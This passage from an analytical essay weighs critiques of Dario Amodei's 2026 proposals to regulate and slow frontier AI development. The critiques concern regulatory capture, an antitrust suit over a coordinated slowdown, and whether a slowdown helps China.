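In July 2026 Amodei proposed compulsory testing before release, exempting less capable models from startups and universities (Quartz, 2026). In August he wrote that the effect of regulation depends on what is in it, and that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones. Sacks, who had left the White House by then, responded by attacking the idea of a federal agency for AI. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices that license American drivers, and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*).

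The wait for approval is a more serious objection than the paperwork. A company with only one model has nothing new to sell while it waits, but a company with several can sell the others. Amodei's July exemption also depends on how capable a model is, so a startup would lose it just as it became a threat to Anthropic. That would be reasonable if capable models are dangerous whoever builds them, but it would also benefit the leading company.

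### Altman, Karpf and the subscribers

Ding quotes an interview in which Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", or using fear to win customers. Altman was talking about the April 2026 announcement that Claude Mythos Preview had found security holes in widely used software.

The announcement did advertise the model, but its claims could still be true, and the makers of the affected software could check whether the holes existed. Anthropic also gave up sales, at least for a time, by restricting access. Altman runs a close competitor and benefits if people dismiss Anthropic's claims as hype. Shortly after the announcement, OpenAI expanded its own programme for giving trusted users access to its models for cybersecurity, so it evidently thought the hazard was real.

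The investor Gavin Baker made nearly the opposite complaint. Kahn reports that Baker thought Amodei's warnings were turning the public against AI and making business harder for the whole industry. If Baker was right, the warnings are poor marketing, except perhaps to the companies and governments that buy security tools. Amodei answered that the public distrusts AI companies mainly because they haven't yet delivered the benefits they promised.

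Karpf objected that the company calling for restraint was the one that was winning, and added that Amodei wasn't concerned enough to delay selling shares to the public. He argued that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, which wanted the government to require everyone to perform the tests and audits that Anthropic already performed.

Karpf also doubted that evaluators working inside Anthropic would stay independent. Bank supervisors can stay independent because the government sends them and can fine the bank. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expected an evaluator earning a fifth of that to apply for one eventually.

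His claim that every proposal favours Anthropic was more convincing in September than it is now. In November Amodei asked for the government to have the power to block training runs, and Anthropic postponed one of its own. Neither step obviously helps a company that is ahead. The doubt about the evaluators will remain until a law requires Anthropic to let them in.

Karpf and Sacks both distrust what Anthropic is doing, but Sacks wants to keep regulators away from AI, while Karpf wants the government to write the rules itself instead of leaving them to the industry. A legislator who agrees with them that Anthropic stands to gain would still have to choose between their policies.

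On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Sacks thinks Anthropic wants to hurt its competitors, whereas the subscribers allege that the competitors are helping each other.

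Salop and Scheffman found that even a cost that falls equally on every company can raise the whole industry's profits, if newcomers can't easily enter and customers have few alternatives. A joint slowdown by AI companies might raise profits in a similar way, since each company would spend less on training and none would lose customers to a better model.

The allegation rests on public statements, and executives who welcomed the same essay may have done so independently. Altman's remark to his staff that OpenAI might coordinate a pause with its rivals is harder for the defence to explain, though companies can consider an agreement without making one. Amodei had openly asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, which suggests that he saw the legal risk and wanted permission first. Altman thought safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

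Whatever the court decides, the suit may make companies more reluctant to warn each other. A lawyer at Birch might now advise against even answering a letter from Alder proposing that both companies stop. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered a Chamber question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

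### The fear that a slowdown helps China

Leavy based his argument largely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. He thinks a country can win the AI race by owning the models everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that Amodei's plan threatens both. Nobody can recall open-weight models once people have copied them, so requiring that every model can be withdrawn would effectively ban them. China already leads in open-weight models. People downloaded Qwen, a Chinese open model, three billion times in six months, and developing countries are starting to build on Chinese AI.

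Uncertainty about the size of the American lead makes the fear stronger. Amodei would have democracies slow down only by as much as they are ahead, but nobody knows exactly how far ahead they are. Suppose the lead is equally likely to be anything from 3 to 15 months. A slowdown that gives up six months would have a one-in-four chance of putting China in front, even though the average lead is nine months. If Chinese companies kept their best models private, Americans might not notice that they had fallen behind until much later.

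Sacks argues that regulation would handicap the United States because China "will not adopt the same constraints". Kahn replies that China's rules on labelling AI-generated content are already stricter than American ones, and that the United States won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material. Neither reply quite answers Sacks, because a labelling rule doesn't slow the training of new models, and the rules on nuclear material didn't require weapons laboratories to work more slowly. Amodei responds to Leavy's concern by saying he wants rules that leave room for open-weight models while dealing with their particular risks, but he would have to explain how a developer could contain a dangerous model after release.

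Bauschard's better reply is that a lead of a few months matters only if it gives one side an ability that the other can't counter, since one country might have the best model while the other has more robots and factories. A very large American lead could also be dangerous. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work before such an advantage became permanent.

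Sacks's two charges also partly conflict. If American rules would quickly drive customers to Chinese models, Anthropic couldn't raise its prices much after its smaller American competitors' costs went up, so it could expect to earn less from the rules.

Expecting China to ignore limits is different from accusing it of using safety appeals as a tactic. An American could easily make that accusation, since Xi's proposal in Shenzhen for joint control of AI would help a country that is behind. Trump, who heard the proposal, once made a similar accusation about global warming. He opposed global AI rules in Shenzhen, but that doesn't show he thought Xi's appeal was a trick, because he also dismisses calls for regulation from Americans.

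### A plot against China and a gift to China

Global Times called Amodei's essay a plan to contain China, and three days later Leavy called it a gift to China. The two claims contradict each other if both describe the plan's main effect on China's position, because the American lead can't both grow and shrink. Both could be true if Amodei meant to harm China but helped it by mistake.

Which of them is closer to the truth depends on the combined effect of the plan's parts. Suppose the lead is nine months, and slower development sets American companies back four months over the next year. Chip controls and a crackdown on copying American models also delay Chinese developers somewhat.

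| Time that Chinese developers lose | American lead a year later |
|---|---|
| None | 5 months |
| 2 months | 7 months |
| 4 months | 9 months |
| 8 months | 13 months |

The plan favors Chinese developers in the first two rows and helps contain them in the last. It does neither if the controls delay Chinese developers exactly as much as the slowdown delays American ones. The dispute is therefore partly about how long the controls delay Chinese developers, which nobody has measured well.

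The two sides may also be using different measures of who is ahead. American companies could keep their lead at the frontier while Chinese open-weight models spread through the rest of the world. Anyone who calls the whole plan a gift or a plot would then have to say which matters more.

The opposite complaints also do not prove that Amodei has found a fair balance, because a plan that made both countries worse off would attract the same complaints.

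Both fears can be sincere, because an official in either country can be sure of what their own country would lose and doubt that the other would lose anything. An official in Beijing can see the chip controls but has to trust that American companies will slow down. An official in Washington can see American companies postponing their training but doesn't know whether the controls will hold or whether China would ever slow down in return.
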